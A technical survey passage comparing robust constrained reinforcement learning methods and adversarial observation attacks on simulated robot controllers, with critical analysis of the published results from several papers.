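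The most informative experiment on separate worst cases is in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (Mankowitz, Calian et al., 2020). The agent acts only in the normal simulator, but at each step the simulator also computes where the same action would have led in three altered versions, for example with three different pole lengths. The reward critic learns from the version with the lowest predicted reward, and the cost critic learns from the version with the highest predicted cost, which can be a different one at the same step.

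This setup let Mankowitz and colleagues make the reward, the constraint, both or neither robust. They trained each variant on six tasks with five random seeds, using two algorithms, D4PG and DMPO. They then tested each variant on nine or ten altered versions of each task that were not used in training. Overshoot is how far the average cost over an episode exceeds the limit, or zero if it doesn't.

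| Robust part | Reward (D4PG / DMPO) | Overshoot (D4PG / DMPO) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 673 / 599 | 0.18 / 0.19 |
| Reward only | 708 / 686 | 0.17 / 0.19 |
| Constraint only | 684 / 674 | 0.11 / 0.12 |
| Both | 734 / 752 | 0.10 / 0.10 |

Protecting only the reward raised the reward and left the overshoot almost unchanged. Protecting the constraint cut the overshoot by more than a third. The reported spreads are 0.04 to 0.05 for overshoot and 57 to 93 for reward, so the reduction in overshoot is clearer than the differences in reward.

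The remaining violations are large. The main text gives limits for four tasks, each either 0.1 or 0.115, so an average overshoot of 0.10 is about as large as the limit. Part of the reason may be that the agent never acts for more than one step in an altered world. The set of altered worlds is also small, as Bossens points out. In one task, a walking robot with altered thigh lengths, the two variants with a robust constraint finished far below the limit, which Mankowitz and colleagues interpret as a sign of too much caution.

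### What fails in the Lagrangian argument

All these methods still use a Lagrange multiplier. Strong duality justifies this in an ordinary constrained problem with one known environment, because it guarantees that a suitable multiplier exists. The proof takes three steps.

1. For a fixed $\lambda$, reward minus $\lambda$ times cost is the total of a single signal, $r - \lambda c$, so the problem is an ordinary one without a constraint.
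2. Each policy visits each pair of state and action with some frequency. The set of achievable frequencies is convex, so if two policies have different frequencies, some policy achieves the average.
3. Reward and cost are both linear in these frequencies. A minimax theorem then lets the maximum over policies and the minimum over $\lambda$ change places.

With separate worst cases, step 1 fails because the reward and the cost come from different worlds, so no single signal in one world adds up to both. Step 2 can also fail. Wang and colleagues construct an example in which the set of frequencies, with each policy measured in its own worst world, is not convex.

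*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the conclusion itself is false, not just the proof. One can picture the example as a machine that earns 1 for each step it runs and 0 for each step it spends in service. The machine can request service, and the request succeeds with a probability between 0.25 and 0.75. The constraint sets a minimum for the discounted amount of service. The reward is lowest when the probability is 0.75, because the machine earns nothing during service, while the discounted amount of service is lowest when the probability is 0.25.

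Let $q$ be the probability that the machine requests service at a given step, and let $\gamma = 0.5$. Their formulas give a worst-case reward of $4/(2 + 0.75q)$ and a worst-case amount of service of $0.5q/(2 + 0.25q)$. The gap between the two problems that the paper reports assumes a minimum of 1, which no policy can reach, since even $q = 1$ gives only 2/9. With a minimum of 0.1, the example works:

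| $q$ | Worst-case reward | Worst-case service |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.000 | 0 |
| 0.42 | 1.727 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 1.455 | 0.222 |

The best permitted policy has $q = 0.42$ and earns 1.727, but no multiplier makes the agent choose it. If the value of service is below about 2.45 per unit, the agent scores highest by never requesting it, and above that by always requesting it. At exactly 2.45 these two policies tie, and every policy in between scores lower. The Lagrangian problem has a value of 1.755, which no policy of this kind can reach while meeting the minimum. The gap of 0.028 is small here, but the agent gets either no service or more than twice the required amount.

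*Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* (2024) restores the theorem by allowing mixtures like the one in the proof of Lemma 2, where the agent picks a policy at random at the start of each run. If the machine always requests service in 45% of runs and never does in the rest, it earns 1.755 with exactly 0.1 units of service on average. This closes the gap, but the machine gets no service in 55% of its runs.

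Gradient methods can get stuck even where duality holds. In *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form*, Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024) give an example with two worlds, one always the worst for reward and the other always the worst for the constraint. Changing one action improves the reward in the first world and worsens the constraint in the second by the same amount. The two gradients cancel, and the agent stays at a policy that is far from the best. They prove a shortfall of at least $3\gamma/(16(1-\gamma))$ in the Lagrangian. For $\gamma = 0.99$ this is about 18.6, where neither the total reward nor the total constraint signal can exceed 100.

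### Methods that don't rely on duality

Kitamura and colleagues proposed a method that avoids adding the reward and cost gradients. It sets a target for the reward, then reduces whichever is larger, the shortfall from that target or the excess over the cost limit. Once it has found a good policy for that target, it raises or lowers the target and repeats, halving the range of possible targets each time.

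*Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) removes the search over targets. It expresses performance as a loss, divides it by a large number, and minimizes the larger of this scaled loss and the worst constraint violation. The scaled loss is so small that any violation above a small tolerance takes priority. On four small test problems with $\gamma = 0.9$, this method was about two to four times as fast as the earlier one.

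The method of Ma and colleagues works directly on the constrained problem:

1. Estimate the worst-case value of the reward and of each constraint.
2. If a constraint fails by more than a tolerance, improve that constraint.
3. If the constraints hold but the reward is below the best safe value so far, improve the reward.
4. Otherwise, save the policy and raise the bar for the reward.

The error in their guarantee doesn't shrink to zero with more training because it includes a term proportional to the largest difference between two worlds in the set. Ma and colleagues added this term after a peer-review discussion exposed a mistake in their proof. The guarantee is therefore weakest when the worlds differ a lot, which is also when a designer most needs robustness. *Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs* (2025) extends this kind of approach to tasks that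 run indefinitely, where performance is measured as an average per step.

The 2026 paper by Kitamura and colleagues overturned the theory behind some of this work by proving that finding a nearly optimal policy for a robust constrained problem is NP-hard, even when the set of worlds is rectangular and the gradients are easy to compute. The problem is hard because the opponent now chooses whether to attack the reward or the constraint, as well as choosing a world. It must attack the same one throughout the run, so its choices in different states depend on each other and the problem as a whole is no longer rectangular.

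In an erratum, Kitamura and colleagues withdrew the main guarantee of their 2024 paper. Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues claim a similarly broad guarantee, that their method finds a near-optimal policy with error $\epsilon$ in a number of updates proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$. Unless P = NP, either their proof has a gap or the constants in this bound can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. The methods may still work well on particular tasks, but a designer can't infer from these theorems that the resulting policy is close to optimal.

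### RHC-UCRL: one adversary for both signals

In 2026, Ganguly and colleagues went back from sets of worlds to an adversary that acts at each step. Their algorithm, RHC-UCRL, starts from a problem with separate worst cases, one adversary for reward and another for the constraint. They point out that these two adversaries can differ and that a single one that minimizes a weighted sum is therefore the wrong tool. They then solve a substitute problem that has a single adversary after all. With their safety signal written as a cost, it is

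$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\nu} \left[ J_r(\pi,\nu) - \lambda \max\left(0,\; J_c(\pi,\nu) - d\right) \right],$$

where $\nu$ is the adversary and $\lambda$ is a large fixed number. The adversary gains nothing from cost below the limit. It lowers reward unless it can push the cost over the limit by enough to make the penalty worth more.

In the floor example, the fast policy scores 60 on the sticky floor and $90 - 7\lambda$ on the wet one. For $\lambda$ above about 6.4, the fast policy's worst score is below the careful policy's 45, so the agent drives carefully, as it does with separate worst cases. Because $\lambda$ is fixed, it can't fall to zero while the adversary is lowering reward.

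Even with the penalty, the adversary can miss violations. In their experiment with a pole on a cart, the highest possible reward is close to 500, the cost limit is 30 and $\lambda$ is 30. If one disturbance removes 300 points of reward without raising the cost above the limit, the adversary chooses it over any disturbance that leaves the reward intact and exceeds the limit by less than 10. A policy could therefore reach a cost of 39 under a disturbance that this adversary would never choose.

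The algorithm isn't given the dynamics. It trains several neural networks to predict the next state and uses their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. After each episode, it chooses the agent's policy by assuming that an adversary is present and that the unknown part of the dynamics is as favourable as the data allow. It then chooses an adversary for that policy by assuming that the unknown part is as unfavourable as the data allow. The first assumption leads the agent to try promising behaviour that it has little data on, and the second leads the adversary to look for failures there.

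Ganguly and colleagues prove bounds on regret and total violation over $T$ episodes. Regret is the total amount by which the agent's worst-case performance falls short of that of the best safe policy. Total violation adds up the excess over the limit in each episode, counting episodes below the limit as zero. Both bounds grow roughly as $\sqrt{T}$, multiplied by terms that measure how hard the dynamics are to learn. If those terms grow slowly enough, the average regret and violation per episode go to zero as $T$ grows.

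The violation bound is weaker than the original constraint because it measures cost under the adversary that the algorithm chose in each episode, not under the one that maximizes cost. The pole policy with a possible cost of 39 could therefore count as having no violation. Both bounds contain a factor $C^H$, where $H$ is the episode length and $C$ depends on how sharply the dynamics and the policies react to small changes. With $C = 2$ and 200 steps, the factor is about $10^{60}$. In the theorem, $\lambda$ grows with the number of episodes, but the experiments fix it at 30 for the cart and 50 for a swinging pendulum.

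In the cart experiment, the adversary alters the cart's velocity and the pole's rate of rotation, and the cost is the cart's distance from the centre. RHC-UCRL came close to a reward of 500 after about 4,000 episodes and stayed under the cost limit. The comparison method, RH-UCRL, earned slightly less and exceeded the limit from about episode 1,000 onward. On the pendulum, RH-UCRL earned more reward but was unsafe throughout the evaluation. However, neither player's objective in RH-UCRL includes a constraint, so its agent had no reason to limit cost even without an adversary. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the adversary's objective from the effect of constraining the agent.

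## Which adversary causes more violations when it perturbs what the agent sees?

The most direct way to compare adversaries is to freeze a trained policy, let each adversary falsify its observations within the same bound, and count the violations. In most such tests, adversaries that raise cost or reward have caused more violations than adversaries that lower reward. But the published gaps are hard to interpret because the attackers often differed in how much they knew about the policy, and one popular "reward-lowering" attack often hardly lowers reward.

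### Five attacks on six tasks

Liu and colleagues published the main comparison in 2023, using three simulated robots (a car, a drone and a four-legged "ant") and two tasks. In the Run task, the robot earns reward for progress towards a distant target and incurs cost when it leaves a corridor or exceeds a speed limit. In the Circle task, the robot runs around a circle that is wider than the region it may use. Episodes last 100 to 300 steps, and the cost limit is 5.

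For each task they trained five policies from different random seeds, using a PID version of Lagrangian PPO, and ran each policy for 50 episodes under each of five attacks. Two attacks were the critic searches for maximum cost and maximum reward, one was uniform random noise, and two were versions of an attack that Zhang and colleagues designed for ordinary reinforcement learning.

That attack, maximum action difference (MAD), looks for the false reading that changes the agent's choice of action the most:

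$$\nu_{\mathrm{MAD}}(s) = \arg\max_{\|\tilde{s}-s\|_p \le \varepsilon} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[\pi(\cdot \mid \tilde{s}) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid s)\right].$$

The adaptive version (AMAD) does the same, but only in the 10% of states where the cost critic predicts the highest cost. In the other states, the agent sees unaltered observations.

The table gives the average cost per episode for policies trained without any adversary.

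| Task | No attack | Random | MAD | AMAD | Maximum cost | Maximum reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 0.16 | 16.7 | 0.04 | 3.7 | 184.0 | 184.1 |
| Drone-Run | 0 | 20.5 | 48.3 | 1.8 | 79.0 | 78.8 |
| Ant-Run | 1.3 | 2.2 | 7.1 | 2.5 | 65.6 | 120.7 |
| Car-Circle | 1.3 | 29.6 | 4.9 | 21.9 | 38.6 | 89.2 |
| Drone-Circle | 4.6 | 14.3 | 42.0 | 29.0 | 24.1 | 20.0 |
| Ant-Circle | 4.5 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 67.4 | 80.6 |

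Both critic searches pushed the average cost to at least four times the limit in every task. In five of the six tasks, each also caused more cost than random noise, MAD or AMAD.

Drone-Circle is the exception, where MAD caused the most cost, followed by AMAD and then the two critic searches. The exact order is uncertain because cost varies widely between episodes in this task (24.1 with a standard deviation of 30.3 for maximum cost, and 42.0 with 37.3 for MAD). A destructive attack can also have a low total cost because, as Fan and colleagues point out, ending the episode early leaves less time for cost to build up.

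In two of the Run tasks, the critic searches probably reached the highest cost possible. A Car-Run episode lasts 200 steps, and both searches caused a cost of about 184 with a standard deviation below 1. Apparently the car passes the speed limit within the first few steps and then stays above it. Drone-Run episodes last 100 steps, and both searches caused a cost of about 79. The equal scores in these tasks therefore don't show that the two attacks are equally strong.

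Random noise alone broke the limit in four tasks, and in both car tasks it caused more violations than MAD or AMAD. In the videos on Liu and colleagues' project page, the Car-Circle agent performs well under random noise, and under MAD it drives badly but stays inside the boundaries. However, the averages for that task are 29.6 under random noise, almost six times the limit, and 4.9 under MAD, with a standard deviation of 24. A few very bad episodes must account for most of the MAD average, and a single video is unlikely to show one.

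### Why the action-difference attack is a poor stand-in

Liu and colleagues describe MAD as an attack that is effective at decreasing reward, and they suggest that its failure to cause violations is due to the lost reward keeping the agent away from danger. But nothing in the formula for MAD refers to reward. The policies in this experiment draw each action from a bell curve whose width $\sigma$ does not depend on the state. For an action with one component and mean $\mu$, the quantity that MAD maximizes is therefore

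$$\frac{\left(\mu(\tilde{s}) - \mu(s)\right)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

Because MAD squares the change, the direction of the change doesn't affect its score. For the car that sets its acceleration to 9 minus its speed reading, MAD gives the false readings 8.5 and 9.5 the same score, although the first makes the car speed up and the second makes it brake.

The argument for using MAD to lower reward is Zhang and colleagues' proof that a policy whose actions barely change can't lose much reward. Liu and colleagues' bound on added cost also depends on how much the policy's actions change. A large change in the action therefore makes both lower reward and higher cost possible, but guarantees neither.

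Liu and colleagues' appendix allows a direct check, because it reports a true reward-minimizing attack on four of the six tasks:

| Task | Reward with no attack | Reward under MAD | Cost under MAD | Reward under minimum-reward attack | Cost under minimum-reward attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561 | 501 | 0.04 | 497 | 0 |
| Drone-Run | 346 | 351 | 48.3 | 265 | 0 |
| Ant-Run | 703 | 692 | 7.1 | 498 | 0.03 |
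| Ant-Circle | 187 | 178 | 4.9 | 68 | 1.2 |

The two attacks are interchangeable only in Car-Run. In Drone-Run, MAD left the reward intact and pushed cost to almost ten times the limit, whereas the reward-minimizing attack cut the reward by nearly a quarter and caused no violations. Anyone who used MAD to represent reward-minimizing adversaries in that task would wrongly conclude that they make the agent unsafe. In Ant-Run and Ant-Circle, MAD barely changed the reward.

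These four tasks are the best evidence that a reward-minimizing adversary can miss safety failures. The policies stayed within the cost limit under an attack that cut their reward by 11% to 64%, but attacks of the same size with a different objective raised their cost to between 66 and 184.

The appendix test omits Car-Circle and Drone-Circle, the tasks where the reward-minimizing adversary might have done better. In Drone-Circle, the three attacks that reduced reward most (MAD, maximum cost and maximum reward) all pushed the cost to at least 20. In Car-Circle, both critic searches lowered reward and raised cost, although MAD lowered reward the most and stayed just under the cost limit. Liu and colleagues' statement that the minimum-reward attack doesn't affect cost therefore covers only four tasks.

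AMAD is not clearly better than MAD either, although Liu and colleagues present it as the stronger baseline. It caused more cost in Car-Run, Car-Circle and Ant-Circle, and less in Drone-Run, Ant-Run and Drone-Circle. In Drone-Run, AMAD caused a cost of 1.8 and MAD caused 48.3. MAD falsifies the drone's readings at every step, so it may lead the drone into dangerous states that it never reaches under AMAD, which attacks only when danger appears.

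### When the reward-maximizing attack loses reward

Liu and colleagues call an attack stealthy if it does not lower the agent's reward. The maximum-reward attack was stealthy in the three Run tasks and in Ant-Circle, but it lowered the reward from 447 to 296 in Car-Circle and from 707 to 122 in Drone-Circle.

The shape of the reward probably explains part of this. In the Circle task, a robot at position $(x, y)$ with velocity $(v_x, v_y)$ earns

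$$\frac{-y v_x + x v_y}{1 + \left|\sqrt{x^2+y^2} - R\right|}$$

per step, plus a term specific to the robot, where $R$ is the radius of the circle. At the same forward motion, a robot one unit away from the circle earns half as much, and a robot four units away earns a fifth. To raise the reward, the attack has to keep the robot close to a curve that its policy already follows well. In the Run task it only has to make the robot faster. The search also ignores its own later attacks, so it can easily push the robot off the curve.

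In these two tasks, the attack made the agent exceed the cost limit without raising its reward. The result about tempting policies applies only to attacks that raise reward, so it doesn't explain these violations.

### Maximum cost against maximum reward

On the Lagrangian PPO policies, the maximum-reward search caused clearly more cost than the maximum-cost search in Ant-Run and Car-Circle, and somewhat more in Ant-Circle. Liu and colleagues call this surprising, though it is less so given their tests on other learning algorithms, which they ran only on the car tasks.

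The SAC-Lagrangian policies were trained with four different bonuses for varied behaviour. The maximum-cost search caused more cost than the maximum-reward search in all eight combinations of bonus and task, for example 112.5 against 43.5 in Car-Circle with the largest bonus. It also caused more cost with CVPO in both tasks (23.2 against 14.4 in Car-Run). With FOCOPS, which like PPO learns only from fresh experience, the maximum-reward search caused more cost in Car-Circle (48.9 against 31.3) but slightly less in Car-Run (25.1 against 27.0).

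The cost search may be weaker on PPO because the cost critic is less accurate. SAC-Lagrangian and CVPO need action critics for their own learning, whereas the PPO agents' action critics were used only for the attacks. Cost is also harder to predict than reward when a safe policy rarely incurs any. Liu and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

Liu and colleagues also tried weighted mixtures of the two objectives on the PPO policies. In Car-Circle, giving reward a quarter, half and three quarters of the weight led to average costs of 84.7, 78.3 and 75.2, with standard deviations of 36 to 41. They saw no clear trend. All three averages are about twice the 38.6 of the pure cost search, so giving reward even a quarter of the weight seems to have helped the search.

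### Four systems and a headline gap

In 2024, Jiang and colleagues compared their attack, which trains an adversary on the reversed safety specification, with three baselines that they classify as reward-lowering. The tasks were PointGoal, where a simulated robot must reach a goal and avoid three hazards; CarCircle, where a car must reach a certain speed on a circular track without hitting a wall; a motor that must turn to a given angle; and a model of a bicycle. Without an attack, the policies violated safety in under 2% of runs.

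The first baseline used the gradient of a reward critic, the second trained an adversary on the negated reward, and the third was MAD. Each result covers 500 runs. A violation here means any entry into an unsafe state, so the percentages cannot be compared with Liu and colleagues' total costs.

In the headline result, for CarCircle at a perturbation size of 0.15, the reversed-specification attack caused violations in 90.4% of runs, and no baseline reached 17%. However, that attack had access to the dynamics and the policy, while the baselines had access to neither and had to use a substitute policy. Jiang and colleagues say they restricted the baselines in this way to make the comparison fair, but it is fair only for the version of their attack that has the same restrictions. The table compares that version with the most successful baseline in each case.

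| System | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.10 | ε = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 5.2% / 3.6% | 9.8% / 6.0% | 20.8% / 7.2% | 38.6% / 11.4% |
| CarCircle | 12.8% / 6.8% | 15.6% / 8.4% | 16.8% / 9.2% | 19.2% / 16.8% |
| Motor | 13.2% / 9.6% | 14.8% / 14.0% | 19.0% / 16.8% | 22.4% / 21.2% |
| Bicycle | 13.0% / 10.2% | 20.0% / 13.6% | 25.8% / 18.2% | 28.8% / 23.0% |

The reversed-specification attack causes more violations in all 16 comparisons, which is unlikely to be luck, but many of the gaps are small. On CarCircle, the rates of 19.2% and 16.8% are 96 and 84 violations in 500 runs, a difference that chance could easily produce. The gap is larger on PointGoal, where the counts are 193 and 57.

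In both cases, knowing the dynamics and the policy raised the violation rate more than changing the objective did. On CarCircle at the largest perturbation size, the increases were 71 and 2.4 percentage points, respectively. On PointGoal, they were 36 and 27.

The baselines were also weak at lowering reward, at least on PointGoal. Without perturbations, the robot reached its goal in more than 95% of runs. At the largest perturbation size, it still reached the goal in 84% to 88% of runs under the three baselines, but in only 50% under the reversed-specification attack. The baseline trained on the negated reward caused a violation in 6.8% of runs and kept the robot from its goal without a violation in another 9.2%. A strong reward-minimizing adversary should have stopped the robot far more often. Part of the 27-point gap may come from poor baselines, and the experiment can't separate this from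 the effect of the baselines' objective.

The baseline trained on the negated reward has exactly the same goal rates on the motor and the bicycle at all four perturbation sizes (86.8%, 82.4%, 77.2% and 66.8%), and its violation rates match at three of the four. Two unrelated systems are very unlikely to produce that pattern, so one set of numbers may be a copying error. This baseline is the strongest one for the motor at the two largest perturbation sizes.

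### What the theorem owes to the reward

Jiang and colleagues also prove that a reward-lowering attack "cannot guarantee" a violation. A single case in which such an attack fails to cause a violation is enough to prove this, so the theorem doesn't show that reward-lowering attacks usually fail or that other attacks succeed.

The example is a robot still far from its goal, whose reward is the smaller of its goal and safety scores. Suppose the goal score is −3 and an attack steers the robot into a hazard, lowering the safety score from 0.4 to −0.2. The reward stays at −3. If the reward were the sum of the two scores, it would fall from −2.6 to −3.2, so an attack designed to lower reward could do so by causing the violation. The argument depends on taking the minimum, so it doesn't apply to other rewards, including those of most constrained agents.

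Jiang and colleagues revised the theory in an extended journal version in January 2026. They added a theorem that their attack is more effective against safety than reward-lowering attacks when the agent's reward comes from a specification. Their proof shows that the two attacks have different objectives. However, they concede that their attack doesn't guarantee a violation either, and they rely on experiments to show that it is more effective, so that claim is empirical rather than proven.

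The new version also predicts that reward-lowering attacks should do better against agents trained with a Lagrange multiplier than against agents trained on a specification, because the attacker can then minimize $r - \lambda c$. The prediction held on PointGoal at the largest perturbation size, where the three baseline attacks caused violations in 6.8% to 11.4% of runs with the specification-trained agent and 12.4% to 19.0% with four agents trained by constrained methods. It failed in the same comparison on CarCircle, where the rates were 10.4% to 16.8% for the specification-trained agent and 8.6% to 13.6% for the others. The paper discusses only the PointGoal comparison. It also doesn't report how often the four constrained agents commit violations without perturbation. Constrained training with a positive cost limit allows some violations, so the attacks may not have caused all of them.

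### A comparison with equal knowledge

The extended version tests six attacks without access to the victim, which is more useful for choosing an objective. Jiang and colleagues added the maximum-cost and maximum-reward searches of Liu and colleagues and ran them with a substitute critic. The averages below are for a perturbation size of 0.15 and cover the four victims, which were trained with PPO-Lagrangian, CPO, CVPO and FOCOPS.

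| Attack | PointGoal | CarCircle |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum cost | 34.2% | 49.8% |
| Maximum reward | 28.0% | 24.6% |
| Reversed specification | 23.2% | 19.3% |
| Adversary trained on the negated reward | 16.9% | 12.4% |
| Gradient of the reward critic, downward | 15.6% | 11.8% |
| MAD | 13.7% | 9.6% |

The adversaries rank in the same order in both tasks, and the maximum-cost search caused the most violations for each of the four victims in each task. This contradicts Liu and colleagues' PPO results, where the maximum-reward search was usually at least as strong. The two studies differ in their tasks, in how they measured violations, and in whether they used substitute critics or the victim's own, so I can't tell which difference matters.

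At this perturbation size, both critic searches also did better than the reversed-specification attack on all four victims in both tasks. In discussing these results, Jiang and colleagues compare their attack only with the three reward-lowering baselines. Using a margin gave the adversary no advantage over using cost here, although it should have helped by providing a signal before any violation happens.

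The extended version also includes a case where a reward-lowering attack caused the most violations. The task is to balance a pole on a cart. For five seconds, the cart has to stay within 0.4 metres of the centre and the pole within 0.2 radians of vertical. At some point in the first two seconds, the pole also has to come within 0.05 radians of vertical and stay there for a second. At a perturbation size of 0.03, the adversary trained on the negated reward made the controller fail this specification in every run, compared with 46% of runs for the reversed-specification attack, 34% for MAD and 22% for the reward-critic attack. At 0.02, none of the four had any effect.

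Jiang and colleagues explain that reward and safety rise and fall together in this task, as they do for the inverted pendulum. That is plausible, but their measure doesn't quite show it, because a run also counts as a failure if the pole never holds still near vertical, even if it doesn't fall. The score for holding still can't exceed 0.05, while the safety score is 0.2 when the cart is centred and the pole upright, so an adversary that lowers whichever score is smaller will usually attack the score for holding still. In some of its successes, the pole may therefore have wobbled without falling.

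### A test with several agents

*Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) provides a more recent comparison. In its main task, six agents cooperate on a simulated robotic hand task, and the adversary falsifies the observations of only some of them. The table gives the average total cost when the adversary attacks three of the six agents with a perturbation size of 0.06. The victims come from four training methods.

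| Victim | No attack | Random | MAD | Maximum cost | Maximum reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACPO | 66.1 | 128.8 | 97.6 | 122.6 | 117.9 |
| MAPPO-Lag | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18.6 | 9.4 |
| WCMASAC | 7.2 | 8.1 | 16.2 | 20.8 | 15.8 |
| HASAC-Lag | 26.9 | 46.9 | 39.7 | 42.2 | 46.7 |

On MAPPO-Lag, the two critic searches caused violations, while random noise and MAD caused none. This is the clearest case for choosing an objective based on cost or reward. But on MACPO and HASAC-Lag, random noise caused more cost than either search. Both policies already had high costs without an attack, and the standard deviations under attack are about a third of the averages for MACPO and a quarter for HASAC-Lag. Zhu and colleagues attacked one, two or three agents for each victim. The maximum-cost search caused more cost than the maximum-reward search in 10 of the 12 combinations of victim and number of attacked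 agents, and both exceptions were on HASAC-Lag.

Zhu and colleagues note that MAD does not explicitly optimize reward or cost. They include no attack that minimizes reward, so their results can't show how a reward-minimizing adversary would compare in this setting.

Their own method first chooses harmful actions for the attacked agents, assuming the healthy agents will adjust, within a limit, to reduce the critic's prediction. It then searches for false readings that produce those actions. With the cost critic, this method raised the cost on MAPPO-Lag to 21.4, compared with 18.6 for the ordinary maximum-cost search. With the reward critic, the cost reached only 12.9.

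The ranking was reversed on a half-cheetah controlled by six agents. The version with the reward critic caused the highest cost for all four victims, and the ordinary maximum-reward search was among the strongest attacks.

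## Does training against reward loss protect the constraint when observations are perturbed?

Training against reward loss does not reliably protect the constraint. Most methods for making a policy robust to perturbed observations were developed for agents with only a reward to protect. When Liu and colleagues added one of these methods to agents with a cost limit, the agents kept most of their reward on unperturbed observations, but in two of six tasks a maximum-cost attack caused about three times as much cost as it did in agents without robustness training. Agents trained against a maximum-cost or maximum-reward adversary were much safer but earned less reward.

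None of the observation studies covered here runs the most direct experiment, which would train a constrained agent against a reward-minimizing adversary and then measure its cost under attack. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) defines the best adversary as the one that leaves the agent with the lowest return and alternates between training the two, but reward is the only signal. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) acknowledges cost-based attacks but leaves them out of its comparisons because its adversary targets reward. The evidence therefore comes from a related method that limits how much perturbed observations can change the agent's actions.

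### How the training methods differ

In their main comparison, Liu and colleagues use the same set-up as in their attack experiments, with a Lagrangian PPO learner and a cost limit of 5. The final $\varepsilon$ is the same in training and testing.

The simplest hardening adds uniform random noise to the readings while the agent collects experience.

The method from reward robustness is the state-adversarial regularizer of Zhang and colleagues, which Liu and colleagues call SA-PPOL in its constrained form. The agent collects experience with true readings. During each policy update, the algorithm takes the recorded states, finds the false reading $\nu(s)$ that changes the agent's action most (the MAD attack), and adds the penalty

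$$\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[\pi(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid \nu(s))\right].$$

Training holds the response to the true reading fixed and pulls the response to the false reading towards it. Zhang and colleagues justify this with their bound on lost reward. Like MAD, the penalty does not depend on whether a change in the action leads towards danger or away from it.

In adversarial training, the agent instead collects its experience under the maximum-cost or maximum-reward search, so the constraint applies to cost under attack.

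Liu and colleagues increase $\varepsilon$ linearly during this training until it reaches its final value. If the increase lasted $N$ rounds, round $n$ would use

$$\varepsilon_n = \varepsilon \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{n}{N}\right).$$

If $\varepsilon$ increases to 0.05 over 50 rounds, the agent would face an $\varepsilon$ of only 0.01 in round 10. This schedule matters because an untrained agent that faces the full attack breaks the constraint almost whenever it moves. The multiplier then rises until standing still, which has no cost, becomes the best policy, and the agent gets no experience of doing the task. Under a weak attack, it can learn the task first, and each later increase in $\varepsilon$ only requires it to stay a little further from the boundary.

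### What the hardened policies did under attack

The table gives average cost per episode under the maximum-cost attack.

| Task | No hardening | Random noise | SA-PPOL | Trained against maximum cost | Trained against maximum reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 184.0 | 183.8 | 13.8 | 0.0 | 0.02 |
| Drone-Run | 79.0 | 0.04 | 52.4 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Ant-Run | 65.6 | 54.5 | 70.5 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
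| Car-Circle | 38.6 | 70.9 | 126.3 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Drone-Circle | 24.1 | 12.9 | 72.8 | 0.9 | 6.8 |
| Ant-Circle | 67.4 | 35.7 | 76.5 | 1.9 | 5.7 |

SA-PPOL helped a great deal in Car-Run and somewhat in Drone-Run, though cost stayed above the limit in both. It made little difference in the Ant tasks and made things worse in Car-Circle and Drone-Circle. Even under MAD, the attack it trains with, SA-PPOL exceeded the limit in three tasks, with costs of 56.9 in Drone-Run, 17.4 in Car-Circle and 23.6 in Drone-Circle.

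A smoother policy may be easier to steer. Under the maximum-reward attack in Car-Circle, the unhardened car's reward fell from 447 to 296, which suggests that the attack threw it off course. The SA-PPOL car's reward rose from 436 to 469, so it was still driving well, but in the wrong place, and its cost was 94. Similarly, under the maximum-cost attack in Drone-Circle, the SA-PPOL drone had a reward of 339, compared with 153 for the unhardened drone. An agent that keeps functioning under attack has more time to accumulate cost. Liu and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

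The contrast in Car-Circle between 126.3 and 1.4 also has two possible causes, because SA-PPOL and adversarial training differ both in the adversary and in how the learner uses it. Two other variants help to separate them. When Liu and colleagues kept the SA-PPOL penalty but replaced MAD with the maximum-cost search, the cost was still 91.1. Training under random noise also disturbs the agent during data collection, as adversarial training does, but the noise has no objective. The cost was then 70.9. So in this task neither a cost-based objective nor disturbed data was enough alone. Liu and colleagues don't report adversarial training with MAD or with a reward-minimizing search, which would complete the comparison.

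### The price in reward, and the runs that failed

Training against maximum cost reduced undisturbed reward in every task:

| Task | No hardening | Trained against maximum cost | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561 | 506 | 10% |
| Drone-Run | 346 | 263 | 24% |
| Ant-Run | 703 | 615 | 12% |
| Car-Circle | 447 | 270 | 40% |
| Drone-Circle | 707 | 310 | 56% |
| Ant-Circle | 187 | 122 | 35% |

Training against the maximum-reward attack reduced reward by about as much, between 11% and 49%. The losses were largest in the Circle tasks, probably because a robot that keeps further from the edge of the permitted region also moves further from the circle and so earns less. Under attack, however, the hardened policy can earn more reward than the unhardened one. In Drone-Circle, the drone trained against the maximum-cost attack earned a reward of 394 under that attack, compared with 153 for the unhardened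 drone.

The reward lost to adversarial training also depends on the learning algorithm. With FOCOPS in Car-Circle, training against the maximum-reward attack left the reward almost unchanged (306, compared with 304 without adversarial training), while training against the maximum-cost attack reduced it to 269. Both adversarially trained policies had costs below 2 under both attacks. However, FOCOPS had less reward to lose, because its reward without adversarial training was far below PPO's 447.

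Liu and colleagues count a policy as failed if it earns less than 30% of the unhardened agent's reward. By that measure, SA-PPOL failed in Drone-Run, Ant-Run and Ant-Circle with the maximum-reward search, and in Ant-Circle with the maximum-cost search. In three of these four cases, the reward was below 1 and the cost was zero under every attack, so ranking by cost alone would put these useless policies first.

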